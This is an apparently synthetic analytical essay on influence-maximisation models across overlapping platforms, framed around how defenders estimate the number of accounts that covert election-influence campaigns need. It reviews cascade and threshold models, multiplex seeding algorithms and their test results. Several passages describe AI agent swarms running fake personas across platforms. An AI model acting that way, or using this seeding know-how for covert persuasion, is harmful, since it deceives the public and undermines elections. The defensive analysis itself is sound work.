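# Influence maximisation across overlapping platforms as a model of AI-run persuasion campaigns

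## Seeds, spread and coordinated influence campaigns

Influence maximisation is the mathematical problem of choosing a few people to start a message so that it spreads to as many others as possible. It began in marketing, where a firm might give free samples to a few customers and hope they recommend the product to friends. The same mathematics applies to political manipulation online. An operator might want the public of one country to see a false story about its election on X, Facebook, TikTok and Telegram, while a defender, such as someone at an election authority, wants to know how many accounts that takes. Many people in the audience use two or more of these platforms. If someone who sees the story on TikTok repeats it on Facebook, the operator reaches part of the Facebook audience without needing extra accounts there. A defender who calculates a number for each platform and adds the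 four together will therefore overestimate how many accounts the operator needs.

Some real influence campaigns run across several platforms. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network, aimed mainly at France, that posted on Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X as well as on Facebook and Instagram. How well the mathematics of influence maximisation fits such campaigns depends on what its terms mean.

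In this field, a network is a set of people and the links between them. Links have a direction, because a follower sees what an account posts, while the account may never see what the follower posts. A seed is a person or account from which a campaign starts spreading a message, and the seeding budget is the number of seeds a campaign can place, or the money they cost. A person is active once they have taken up the message and can pass it on. In the basic models, an active person stays active.

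### Two models of spread

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) studies two models of how activity spreads along a network's links, and researchers still use both.

In the independent cascade, each link has a probability of passing on activation. A person who has just become active gets one chance to activate each contact who is still inactive. The process runs in rounds and stops when a round activates nobody. Suppose Ana's posts reach Ben and Carla, and Ben's posts reach Carla. Ana has a 50% chance of activating Ben and a 20% chance of activating Carla, and Ben has a 40% chance of activating Carla. If Ana is the only seed, Ben becomes active with probability 0.5. Carla can get the message directly from Ana, with probability 0.2, or through Ben, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Both routes fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64,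 so Carla becomes active with probability 0.36. Ana's expected reach, including herself, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.36 = 1.86 people. Ben as the seed would reach 1.4 and Carla only herself, so an operator with one seed to place should choose Ana.

In the linear threshold model, the influence of a person's contacts adds up, instead of each contact making a separate attempt to persuade them. Each contact has a weight, and the weights bearing on any one person total at most 1. The person becomes active, meaning they take up the message, once the combined weight of their active contacts reaches a threshold. Because individual thresholds are unknown, the model draws each one at random between 0 and 1. Suppose that Dan pays attention to Ana with weight 0.3, to Ben with weight 0.4 and to Carla with weight 0.2. If only Ana is active, Dan becomes active if his threshold is 0.3 or lower, which happens 30% of the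 time. His chance is 70% if Ana and Ben are active, and 90% if all three are. Suppose also that Ben pays attention to Ana with weight 0.5, and that the operator seeds only Ana. Ben becomes active half the time. Dan's chance is 70% when Ben is active and 30% when he is not, which averages to 50%. Ana's expected reach, counting herself, is therefore 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 people. If the operator seeds Carla too, Dan's chance rises to 70% and the expected reach to 3.2.

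### Choosing the seeds

In the problem that Kempe and colleagues set, σ(S) is the expected number of people who are active at the end of a campaign that starts from the set of seeds S. The task is to find, for a given k, the set of k people for which σ(S) is largest. The defender in the opening picture wants to know the fewest seeds that can reach a given share of the audience, which is the reverse problem and is called least-cost influence in the literature.

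Checking every possible set of seeds is infeasible. Kempe and colleagues ran their tests on a network of 10,748 people, which has roughly 10<sup>88</sup> possible sets of 30 seeds. They also proved the problem NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that finds the exact best set in every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They instead proposed a greedy method, which picks the person who adds most to the expected reach, then the person who adds most given that first choice, and so on until all the seeds are chosen.

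Greedy methods can go badly wrong in other settings. Here they cannot, because reach has a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns: a further seed adds no more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, if every member of S also belongs to T, then

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T)

for any additional seed v. A small case makes this concrete. Take three candidate seeds, and assume for simplicity that their followers always take up what they post and pass it no further. A teacher reaches six people, counting herself. A nurse reaches six different people. A shopkeeper reaches seven: himself, three of the teacher's followers and three of the nurse's. On her own the teacher is worth six people, but once the shopkeeper is a seed she is worth only three. With two seeds to place, the greedy method takes the shopkeeper first and then either of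 the women, and reaches ten. The best pair is the teacher and the nurse, who reach twelve. Greed has cost the operator two people, and has still delivered 83% of the best result.

Kempe and colleagues showed that the independent cascade has diminishing returns by imagining that they tossed the coin for every link before the spread began and kept only the links that succeeded. A set of seeds then activates exactly the people it can reach along the remaining links. A new seed adds only the people it can reach and the others cannot, and having more of those other seeds can shrink that group but never enlarge it. This holds for every outcome of the coin tosses, so it holds for the average. For the linear threshold model, they found an equivalent picture in which each person keeps at most one incoming link, chosen with a probability equal to its weight, and the same argument applies.

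The greedy method's guarantee follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the seeds picked so far reach fewer people than the best k seeds would. Adding all k of the best seeds would close the gap, so at least one of them would close at least a k-th of it alone, and the greedy method always picks somebody at least that good. Each pick therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k picks leave a gap of at most (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup> of the best possible reach. That limit is 25% for two seeds and rises with k, but it stays below 1/e, about 37%, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The greedy method thus secures at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reach. A planner has to estimate reach by simulating the spread many times, which slightly weakens the formal guarantee, but running more simulations can make the loss as small as the planner likes.

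The 63% guarantee depends on the thresholds being random. Suppose the operator knew that Dan's threshold was exactly 0.6, and suppose Ben no longer listened to Ana. Ana puts a weight of 0.3 on Dan and Ben puts 0.4, so neither moves him alone, but together they put 0.7 and he takes up the message. Adding Ben to an empty set of seeds now gains one person, Ben himself, while adding him to a set that contains Ana gains two. Returns increase, so the guarantee no longer holds. Kempe and colleagues also proved that when everyone's threshold is fixed at a known value such as one half, no efficient method can guarantee any worthwhile fraction of the best reach unless P equals NP. If most people took up a story only after hearing it from some definite number of contacts, attackers would find it hard to choose good seeds, and defenders would find it equally hard to predict the attackers' best choice.

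The test network linked physicists who had written papers together. Under the linear threshold model, greedily chosen seeds reached about 18% more people than the researchers with the most links did, and over 40% more than the researchers at the shortest average distance from everyone else. Prominent people tend to cluster, so seeding all of them targets the same audience several times.

For estimating a budget, a more important result of the same experiments is that reach per seed depended heavily on the chance of each link succeeding. Reach per seed is the expected number of people reached for each seed, including the seed. When Kempe and colleagues set the chance to 1% in the independent cascade, each seed brought in only three further people on average, for a reach of about four. At 10%, the first seed, if sensibly chosen, reached more than 2,000 people, nearly a quarter of the network.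 Adding more of the prominent researchers as seeds then made almost no difference, and past twelve seeds, picking people at random worked better than picking the best connected. Kempe and colleagues chose these probabilities by hand and did not try to infer them from people's behaviour.

Computing power is no longer much of a constraint. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (Seddighin, 2026) gives an algorithm that keeps essentially the 63% guarantee and whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, however many seeds the user wants. Zhang (2026) reached the same result independently, working with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*. The time bounds of earlier methods with this guarantee also grew with the number of seeds. The 63% is unlikely to improve much in networks whose links have a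 direction, because beating it there is NP-hard, as Seddighin notes. Both sides still lack the input these algorithms need, which is a map of who listens to whom with a believable probability on every link.

### Influence operations and AI agents

An influence operation is a coordinated campaign that hides who is behind it in order to affect public opinion or debate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly defines influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who conceal their identity or intentions. Meta's term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, covers only efforts in which fake accounts are central. Both definitions depend on deception about the source. The content may be true. Meta found that a network working on the 2026 Armenian elections repeatedly promoted genuine news articles that suited its aims. A party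 that advertises under its own name is not running an influence operation, even if the advertisement is misleading.

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes what large groups of these agents could do for a campaign. Older networks of automated accounts could be detected because they copied one another, but agents can vary the wording of every post. Each agent can maintain a persona, an invented identity with its own memory and manner, across several platforms. Agents can post at all hours and adjust to responses as they arrive. They can also coordinate, so one operator might use thousands of personas to pursue a single goal.

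Some of this has already happened, though part of it is still forecast. Every network in Meta's report used generative AI, if only for profile photographs. The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that agents had opened and run fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. However, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of African information systems, describes the wide use of fully autonomous swarms as unproven.

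In the model's terms, cheap personas lower the cost of a seed, and better-tailored text may raise the probability that influence passes along a link. The basic model treats the links between people as fixed, but Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to enter communities and win followers there, which creates links that did not exist when the planner chose the seeds.

### The argument

Researchers have extended the 2003 problem to multiplex networks, which link the networks of different platforms through the people who use more than one. Applying this work to influence operations suggests an argument with five premises.

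1. Exposure on any one platform is enough to activate a person. Kuhnle, Alim and colleagues (2018), in *Multiplex Influence Maximization in Online Social Networks with Heterogeneous Diffusion Models*, build this into their definitions: someone who becomes active on one network is active, whatever the others have shown them.

2. A shared user, meaning a person active on two or more platforms, who becomes active passes the message on everywhere. Kuhnle and colleagues make the crossing certain. The behaviour they had in mind was the linking of accounts so that a post on Twitter appeared automatically on Facebook, and the reverse.

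3. Seeds are existing users whom the campaign can win over at a fixed price. Zhang states the usual convention, under which anyone in the network can serve as a seed and every seed costs the same. An operation that creates or buys its accounts adds newcomers to the network, and they may have no followers at all.

4. Links between users are the channel of spread. In both the independent cascade and the linear threshold model, a message moves only from an active person to that person's contacts. Neither has a place for a feed that shows people posts by strangers.

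5. Being active is the outcome the campaign wants. The quantity σ(S) counts people who have taken up a message and can pass it on, which is some way from counting changed opinions or votes. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns and treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

Users who are on more than one platform lower the number of seeds a campaign needs, so a defender who models one platform at a time misjudges that number.

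In an invented example, separate calculations give 50 seeds for each of the four platforms, so the defender expects a campaign of 200 accounts and may dismiss a cluster of 120 as too small to matter. If the model's premises hold, shared users could make 120 enough. If people seldom carry a story from one platform to another, the number needed would be closer to 200. It could exceed 200 if people had to meet the story on more than one platform before taking it up, because the separate calculations assume that one is enough. If feeds did most of the distribution, the number of accounts, large or small, would be a poor guide to reach. Even a campaign that reached everyone the model predicts, with the predicted number of accounts, might not change any votes.

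## Modelling several platforms joined by shared users

Kuhnle and colleagues describe a multiplex network in which each platform is a layer with its own graph of who influences whom and its own spreading model. Twitter might follow the linear threshold model while Foursquare, a location-sharing app, follows the independent cascade model. They let the layers differ because people use platforms differently and earlier research found that even two cascades on the same platform can fit different models.

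When a shared user becomes active on one platform, she always becomes active on her other platforms too. The message spreads within each platform according to that platform's model, and shared users carry it between platforms, until nobody new becomes active. The total counts each person once, however many accounts she has. If a campaign reaches 1,000 people on Facebook and 1,000 on TikTok, and 300 people are in both groups, its reach is 1,700.

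Kuhnle and colleagues illustrate the effect with three people. Persons a and b use both platforms, and c uses only platform 1. On platform 1, c takes up a message only if both a and b are active, and nobody there influences b. On platform 2, a activates b with probability, say, 0.4. If an operator seeds a, a model of platform 1 alone predicts a reach of 1, because b never becomes active. A model of platform 2 alone predicts 1.4, and does not include c. In the multiplex, if a activates b on platform 2, b is also active on platform 1, so c takes up the message too. The expected reach is therefore 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8, including a 0.4 chance of reaching c that neither single-platform model predicts. An analyst who could see only platform 1 would find b repeating the message with no visible source, and might well count b as a second seed.

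Merging the two platforms into one network of three people does not reproduce this behaviour. With fixed thresholds, seeding a would always give the same result, but in the multiplex it activates b only 40% of the time. In the independent cascade, the link from b to c must have probability 0, because seeding b alone never activates c. The link from a to c must then have probability 1, because seeding a and b together always activates c. But then a alone would always activate c, and in the multiplex it does so only 40% of the time. The same reasoning, with weights in place of probabilities, rules out the linear threshold model with random thresholds.

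### Turning several networks into one

A merged network can work if it contains more nodes than people. In *Least Cost Influence Maximization Across Multiple Social Networks*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) use extra nodes to merge several platforms into one network, so that any algorithm written for a single network can run on all of them. They study least-cost influence with a limit on the number of steps. In their main model, each user has a threshold on each platform and becomes active once the combined weight of their active contacts on any one platform meets their threshold there.

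Their lossless scheme gives each user one node per platform, which receives influence on that platform, and one gateway node, which passes influence on. If Ana influences Ben on Facebook with weight 0.4, the merged network links Ana's gateway to Ben's Facebook node with weight 0.4, and that node keeps Ben's Facebook threshold. The links among Ben's own nodes are strong enough that when one becomes active, the rest follow at the next step.

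A message therefore needs two steps to get from one person to the next. It goes from Ana's gateway to Ben's Facebook node, then to Ben's gateway, from which it can reach his contacts on every platform. The gateway makes all his contacts wait equally long, which preserves the order in which people become active. If Zhang and colleagues had linked Ben's Facebook and TikTok nodes directly, his Facebook contacts would have heard from him one step before his TikTok contacts. They proved that a person is active after d steps on the original platforms exactly when that person's gateway is active after 2d steps in the merged network. Each active person also accounts for the same number of active nodes, so seeds that reach 40% of the people reach 40% of the nodes.

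Merging the platforms makes the network larger. With k platforms and n users, the merged network has (k + 1)n nodes and k(k + 1)n extra links that only synchronise each user's nodes. For a million people and four platforms, that makes five million nodes and 20 million extra links. A variant that connects each user's nodes through a hub halves the extra links in this case, but a message then takes three steps per person. Leaving out the nodes for platforms that a person does not use shrinks the network further. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, four networks contain 80%, 60%, 30% and 20% of all users, and leaving out the unused nodes cuts the total from 5 nodes per user to 2.9.

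The lossy schemes go further and keep only one node per person. They add up a person's influence from all platforms and compare it with a combined threshold, so they lose track of which platform the influence came from. Suppose a user has eight contacts on each of two platforms, and each contact has weight 0.1. Her threshold is 0.1 on platform 1 and 0.7 on platform 2, so one active contact on platform 1 is enough to influence her. If the scheme treats the platforms equally, the combined threshold is 0.8, and without help from platform 2 all eight contacts on platform 1 must be active. A better scheme gives more importance to platforms where the person is easy to influence, measured by the total weight of her contacts there divided by her threshold. This gives platform 1 an importance of 8 and platform 2 about 1.14. The scheme then requires two active contacts on platform 1, still one more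 than she needs.

The lossy network can underestimate how far influence spreads, but it never overestimates it. If the influence on a person is below the threshold on every platform, the combined influence is below the combined threshold too, so nobody becomes active in the lossy network who would not become active in reality. Seeds chosen on it are therefore always sufficient, but there may be more of them than necessary, and a defender who relied on it would overestimate how many seeds the operator needs. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the excess was small when only 5–7% of people were shared users, and the calculation ran two to four times faster. When 80% of people were shared, the lossless scheme needed only about 55% as many seeds as the best lossy one.

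Zhang and colleagues also built lossless versions for the independent cascade and for random thresholds. They left for future work the case where each platform follows a different kind of model, so their method does not cover the three-person example.

### When diminishing returns survive

The greedy method's 63% guarantee depends on diminishing returns, and joining networks could destroy them even if every platform had them separately. Kuhnle and colleagues found a condition on the individual layers that prevents this, which they call generalised deterministic submodularity. A layer meets it if its expected reach is a probability-weighted average over a set of possible processes, each with diminishing returns and an outcome determined entirely by the seeds. The independent cascade and the linear threshold model with random thresholds both qualify, because the coin-toss argument of Kempe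 and colleagues, and its equivalent for thresholds, split them into such processes.

If every layer meets the condition, so does the multiplex. The proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Toss all the coins on all the platforms in advance. The platforms' coins are independent, so the probability of a combined outcome is the product of the separate probabilities. From here on, nothing is random.

2. Let A be everyone who ends up active, on any platform, when the campaign starts from the seed set S, and let B be the same for another seed set T. The spread from S has finished, so the people in A cannot activate anybody else on any platform. The same is true of B.

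3. Put the two groups together and ask whether they could jointly activate someone new on, say, Facebook. Diminishing returns on Facebook mean that the reach of A and B combined, plus the reach of the people they have in common, is at most the reach of A plus the reach of B. On Facebook A reaches only itself, and so does B. The people they have in common reach at least themselves. Subtracting them leaves the combined group with a reach no larger than its own size, so it activates nobody new.

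4. Starting from S and T together therefore activates exactly the people whom S or T would have activated separately.

5. The rest is the same as for a single network: a further seed adds only the people whom the other seeds miss, in every outcome and so on average.

Step 4 shows that the condition fails if, in any given outcome, someone needs two influences that the two seed sets can supply only together. Person c needs two such influences. Seeding b when there are no other seeds gains one person, b, but adding b when a is already a seed raises the expected reach from 1.8 to 3, a gain of 1.2, so returns increase. Platform 1's fixed threshold breaks the condition even before the platforms are joined. A layer in which people follow the majority of their contacts can break it in the same way. Kuhnle and colleagues included such a layer in some of their tests, and the 63% guarantee does not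 apply to those.

Diminishing returns can also fail because exposures through different channels reinforce each other. Ali, Jasrotia and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Algorithms for Budget Splitting in Multi-Channel Influence Maximization*, study how an advertiser should divide money between billboards and seeds in a social network. They add together the influence of the billboards, the influence of the network and a bonus for people whom both channels reach. For each person, the bonus is the chance that a billboard influences them multiplied by the chance that a seed activates them. A billboard is therefore worth more to an advertiser who already has seeds, so diminishing returns no longer hold across the two channels.

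Suppose two channels each have an independent 50% chance of influencing a given person. The multiplex rule, which needs only one success and counts everyone once, gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 expected people. The formula used by Ali and colleagues adds the overlap instead of subtracting it, which gives 1.25. That can be a reasonable measure of advertising pressure, but it is no longer a count of people. Ali and colleagues prove a replacement for the usual 63% guarantee, and it weakens as the reinforcement between channels grows. It depends on how close the problem comes to diminishing returns, on a scale where 1 means it has them fully, and on how far its total departs from a simple sum of separate contributions. If both measures equal 1, the guarantee is still 63%. If the first drops to 0.5 and the second stays at 1, it is 39%. The combining rule determines whether the model treats a second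 exposure on another platform as wasted or as making the first more effective, so the choice of rule should rest on evidence about how people respond.

### Choosing seeds for the whole or for each platform

Kuhnle and colleagues offer two algorithms for choosing the seeds. Influential Seed Finder (ISF) applies the greedy method to the whole multiplex and includes the crossings in its simulations. If every layer meets the condition above, the 63% guarantee holds. ISF needs a map of every platform and a list of which accounts belong to the same person, and it is slow on large networks.

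Knapsack Seeding of Networks, or KSN, works on one platform at a time. It runs an ordinary single-network algorithm on each platform for one seed, two seeds and so on up to the full budget, and records how many people each number of seeds would reach there. It then has to decide how many seeds each platform should get. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which somebody with limited room must choose the most valuable combination of items. Kuhnle and colleagues give this example:

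| Seeds on the platform | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach on platform 1 | 0 | 200 | 350 | 400 | 425 |
| Reach on platform 2 | 0 | 600 | 601 | 602 | 603 |
| Reach on platform 3 | 0 | 200 | 210 | 214 | 214 |

An operator with four seeds does best by putting two on platform 1 and one on each of the others, for a total of 350 + 600 + 200 = 1,150. Putting all four on platform 2, which has the best single seed, would yield 603.

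The separate calculations can run in parallel, which makes KSN much faster. In one test it selected 100 seeds in a simulated multiplex of 17 layers and 1.5 million people in about five hours. But adding up the columns counts a shared user once for every platform, and it leaves out everyone the message reaches only by crossing between platforms. KSN can also overlook good seeds. Someone with 50 followers on each of four platforms, 200 in all, may be passed over on every platform for people who have 100 followers there and none elsewhere.

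Kuhnle and colleagues proved that, provided returns diminish on each layer, KSN reaches at least this fraction of the best possible reach:

(1 − ε)α / ((o + 1)k)

Here α is the fraction of the optimum that the single-network algorithm guarantees, ε is a small loss from solving the knapsack problem approximately, o is the number of shared users and k is the number of layers. With 500 shared users, three layers, α = 0.632 and a negligible ε, the formula gives 0.632 / 1,503, or about 0.04% of the optimum.

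The formula gives such a low value because the proof bounds the effect of crossings by treating every shared user as a seed on each platform. The best seed set's total reach is at most the sum of its reach on the k platforms. By diminishing returns, its reach on each platform is at most the reach of the original seeds plus the separate reach of each of the o shared users. The bound is therefore a sum of (o + 1)k quantities, each at most KSN's result divided by (1 − ε)α.

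The following example comes close to this worst case. One person on platform 1 has 500 followers, all of whom also use platform 2. Each of these shared users has 501 followers of their own on platform 2, who follow nobody else. Everyone always passes the message on, and the operator has one seed. On platform 1 alone, the best seed reaches 501 people. On platform 2 alone, any shared user reaches 502, so KSN chooses one of them and the campaign stops at 502 people. Seeding the person on platform 1 would have reached 251,001 people, because all 500 shared users would have carried the message across, so KSN achieves 0.2% of the optimum.

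Real networks seldom have audiences so large, so separate and so completely hidden behind one person. Kuhnle and colleagues tested KSN on three simulated networks of 1,000 accounts each, with 500 shared users, and the five seeds it chose activated more than 80% of the people. Since no method can activate more than 100%, KSN achieved at least 80% of the optimum, nearly 2,000 times the figure from the formula, although the formula did not strictly apply because one of the three layers followed the majority rule. ISF did better than KSN in this setting, but with no shared users KSN did at least as well. ISF also did better on a network of Twitter and Foursquare users, while the two were very close on a network of scientists who had written papers together, with research fields as the layers.

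A defender therefore can't rely on the 0.04% as a prediction that an operator who plans platform by platform will fail. The formula allows such a failure, but the tests suggest that a planner who ignores crossings usually loses much less. The operator also benefits from crossings, because shared users pass the message on whether or not the algorithm accounted for them.

### Learned methods

Recent work mostly tries to find good seeds faster by training neural networks on simulated campaigns. *MIM-Reasoner* (2024), an early example for multiplex networks, combines a statistical model of the spread with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. *REM* (Nguyen, Dam and colleagues, 2025) starts from a collection of seed sets whose reach has already been simulated. One neural network learns to represent each set as a point in a continuous space, where similar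 sets lie close together. Several other networks learn to predict the reach of any set, so that it need not be simulated every time. REM then moves through the space towards points with higher predicted reach, turns them back into seed sets, adds the most promising ones to its training data and repeats.

On the smaller test networks, this made little difference. On a network of interactions among a plant's genes and proteins, with 1% of the nodes as seeds and the independent cascade, REM reached 2,431 nodes and ISF 2,415. On a network of scientific papers linked by citations, ISF reached 398 nodes and REM 347. REM's advantage appeared on a network of 1.9 million Twitter users from the time of the 2015 Paris attacks, where it reached about 14% more people than MIM-Reasoner with 1% of users as seeds. Nguyen and colleagues report that ISF and KSN ran out of memory on that network, although Kuhnle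 and colleagues had run KSN on 1.5 million people by using a faster single-network algorithm and a large server. Nguyen and colleagues also report that REM led by 10% and 15% on the two Twitter networks under the linear threshold model, with 20% of users as seeds, but the figures in their table give a lead of less than 3% on both.

REM keeps both of the multiplex rules, that a shared user who takes up a message on one platform always takes it up on the others, and that each person is counted once. It also assumes that the planner has the full map. Its tests could not have exposed a problem with the first rule because, according to a longer version of the paper, *REM* (2025), the three layers of the Twitter networks are retweets, mentions and replies. These all belong to one platform, and a "shared user" is an account that does more than one of these things. When such an account takes up a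 message, it has by definition taken it up in every layer. By contrast, somebody who reads a story on TikTok and also has a Facebook account still has to decide to post it there.

*Influence Maximization in Multi-layer Social Networks Based on Differentiated Graph Embeddings* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this rule. In its model, a person who becomes active in one layer becomes active in another only with some probability, whereas Kuhnle and colleagues treat this as certain. The paper's method, Inf-MDE, simulates a small cascade from each person and uses a neural network to summarise it as a list of numbers, called an embedding. People with similar embeddings tend to reach the same audience. A further model scores everyone using the distances between embeddings and information about communities, and the highest scorers become the seeds.

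The researchers chose the crossing probability rather than estimating it from behaviour. They also assume that everyone is present in every layer, which would mean the whole audience uses every platform. Their test networks are small, and none has platforms as its layers. They include 39 workers in a tailor's shop, 71 lawyers and 241 doctors, with layers such as friendship, collaboration and professional advice. The largest links 2,302 users of an academic networking site.

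On that site, with 10% of users as seeds and the independent cascade, KSN reached 1,531 people and Inf-MDE 1,621, so planning layer by layer reached only about 6% fewer people even though every user was shared. Under the linear threshold model, KSN reached just 247, barely more than the 230 seeds, while Inf-MDE reached 1,564. The threshold results in these tests are hard to interpret, so this gap may not mean that KSN failed badly. Among the lawyers, ISF reached 18 people and Inf-MDE 62.5. ISF's total is 28% of Inf-MDE's, far below the 63% that ISF guarantees when its condition is met. Either Lin and colleagues' threshold model does not meet the condition, or they chose ISF's seeds for a different model from the one they tested.

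Ranking individuals is a narrower problem than choosing a set of seeds. In *Identifying Super Spreaders in Multilayer Networks*, Czuba, Stolarski and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on simulated cascades in hundreds of networks to rank people in networks it had not seen. The model estimates how far and how fast a message would spread if each person were the only seed. They point out that the best individuals may not make the best set. They also test a version in which a person must receive the message in every layer before becoming active, but that person then becomes active in all layers, so crossing between layers remains certain.

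All these systems learn from simulated spread. If the simulation overstates how readily people carry a story from one platform to another, a neural network trained on it will reproduce the error. Among the test networks in this line of research, the pairing of Twitter and Foursquare comes closest to the defender's problem, because it matches the accounts that real people held with two separate companies. But Kuhnle and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues took only the accounts and their links from the platforms, except that Kuhnle and colleagues also used some tweet counts to set the weights. Both groups simulated the spread itself, and their models assumed that every crossing between platforms succeeds.

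## How shared users change the number of seeds needed

Zhang and colleagues state the least-cost influence problem for several platforms at once. Let U be everyone who uses at least one of the platforms, β the share of them that the campaign wants to reach, and d the number of steps in which the message can spread. The task is to find the smallest set of seeds S for which

|A<sub>d</sub>(S)| ≥ β|U|

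where A<sub>d</sub>(S) is the set of people, seeds included, who are active after d steps. A defender can solve this for all the platforms together, or she can solve it for each platform and add up the answers. The gap between the two totals is her error if she models one platform at a time.

### Planning platforms separately or together

Zhang and colleagues measured this gap on two datasets. The first contains 48,277 Twitter users and 44,992 Foursquare users, including 4,100 people, about 5% of the total, who had accounts on both. The second links scientists who had written papers together in condensed matter physics, high-energy theory or network science, and about 7% of them had published in more than one of these fields. The co-author data included the strength of each link. The Twitter and Foursquare data showed only who was linked to whom, so the researchers drew the strengths at random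 and scaled them to add up to 1 for each person. They also drew everyone's thresholds at random, let the message spread for four steps and, in most tests, aimed to reach 80% of people.

On Twitter and Foursquare, choosing seeds separately for each network and pooling them took about 47% more seeds than choosing them on the joined network. On the co-author networks, it took about 30% more. In the earlier example, separate calculations for four platforms gave a total of 200 accounts. If the same ratios held there, choosing seeds on the joined network would reduce that total to about 136 accounts using the first ratio, or 154 using the second.

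The algorithm in these tests had access to the thresholds the researchers had drawn, so it could search for people who were one contact short of taking up the message. No real operator has this information, so a real campaign would need more seeds than the tests suggest. Because both ways of planning had this advantage, it is hard to say whether it makes the gap between them too large or too small.

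Shared users may also explain only part of the gap. Somebody who plans each network separately has to reach the target share in every one, while somebody who plans them together can concentrate on the network where people are easiest to reach. This saves seeds even if nobody uses two platforms. Suppose that platforms A and B have 1,000 users each and none in common. Each seed on A reaches 40 new people until everybody there is active, and each seed on B reaches 10. Reaching 80% of each platform takes 20 seeds on A and 80 on B, or 100 in total. Reaching 80% of the combined 2,000 users takes 25 seeds on A, which reach everyone there, and 60 on B, or 85 in total. Separate planning therefore takes 18% more seeds.

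The results on Twitter and Foursquare fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the target to 40%, only 27% of the seeds were people who used Foursquare alone, but 70% of the people reached were on Foursquare. That works out to more than half of Foursquare's users and less than a third of Twitter's. Kuhnle and colleagues found an even larger effect in a simulation of three networks with no shared users. When they split the seeds evenly between the networks, they needed 40 to match what 20 well-placed seeds achieved. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the two causes by repeating their comparison with each shared user replaced by two separate users, one on each network, but they do not report such a test.

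They report a comparison that avoids most of this problem, because the target is a single network. They chose seeds to reach 80% of that network, first using only its own links and then using the joined network. Using the joined network reduced the number of seeds needed by 9% for condensed matter, 17% for Foursquare and 25% for high-energy theory. According to the published counts, about 8% of the condensed matter researchers and 9% of the Foursquare users also belonged to another network in the data, compared with 34% of the high-energy theorists. The network with the highest proportion of shared users had the largest reduction, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Foursquare's reduction was nearly twice that of condensed matter despite a similar proportion of shared users.

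Shared users were also much more common among the seeds than in the population. At a 40% target, they made up about a quarter of the seeds in both datasets. At a 20% target, they accounted for more than half of the total influence. A shared user has contacts on two networks, which makes her a good choice when the campaign can place only a few seeds. As the target rises, the algorithm uses up the best-placed shared users and selects other people. Few influence operations could realistically reach 80% of an audience, so the tests with low targets are probably closer to what a defender faces. However, the headline figures of 47% and 30% are not broken down by target.

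Kuhnle and colleagues used the same Twitter and Foursquare data to ask how many people a fixed number of seeds would reach. With 50 seeds, their greedy algorithm for the whole multiplex reached 20% more people than putting every seed on the better of the two platforms. This gain again combines the benefits of shared users and of dividing the seeds well.

### Percentages of a shrinking population

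Kuhnle and colleagues simulated three networks of 1,000 accounts. They created each shared user by picking one account at random from each network and treating the three as one person. KSN activated 80% of the multiplex with five seeds when the networks had 500 shared users, compared with only about 35% when they had none.

Some of this increase is arithmetic, because each shared user replaces three people, so creating 500 of them reduces the population from 3,000 to 2,000. Kuhnle and colleagues describe the 500 as a sixth of the original 3,000 users, but they are a quarter of the remaining 2,000, and half of each network's users are also on the other two.

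The paper does not state which total its percentages are based on. It defines reach as counting each person once, so reaching all 2,000 people would be only 67% of the original 3,000. A result above 80% must therefore be a share of the 2,000, unless the chart departs from that definition and counts accounts.

| | No shared users | 500 shared users |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 3,000 | 2,000 |
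| Share reached by five seeds | about 35% | over 80% |
| People reached | about 1,050 | over 1,600 |
| People reached per seed | about 210 | over 320 |

The percentage more than doubles, but the number of people reached rises by only about half. If the five seeds had still reached only 1,050 people, the result would have risen from 35% to 52.5% because the population was smaller. If the chart counts accounts rather than people, more than 80% means at least 2,400 of the 3,000 accounts. Up to 1,000 of these could be shared users' second accounts, so they belong to at least 1,400 people, and the number of people reached may have risen by as little as a third.

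A real increase remains in either case, but it has two possible causes. Shared users carry messages between platforms, and they also have three sets of contacts while everyone else has one. In the simulation, the three networks kept all their links while the number of people fell by a third, so the average number of links per person rose by half. The experiment cannot show how much each cause contributed.

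### Adding platforms to a fixed target

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of adding networks. They began with 10,000 people and drew 4,000 of them at random for each network. Within a network, they linked any two people with a probability of 0.25%, which gave each member about ten contacts. The target was always 6,000 people. As the number of networks rose from two to five, the number of seeds needed fell several-fold, and they concluded that a new social network greatly increases the spread of information.

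But the target becomes easier as networks are added. Each person has a 60% chance of being left out of any one network, so the chance of being left out of two is 0.6² = 36%, and the chance of being left out of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Two networks therefore contain about 6,400 different people, and five contain about 9,200. The following figures, calculated from the design of the experiment, show how much else changes:

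| Networks | Different people present | 6,000 as a share of them | Share of them on two or more networks | Contacts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,400 | 94% | 25% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 7,840 | 77% | 45% | 15.3 |
| 4 | 8,704 | 69% | 60% | 18.4 |
| 5 | 9,222 | 65% | 72% | 21.7 |

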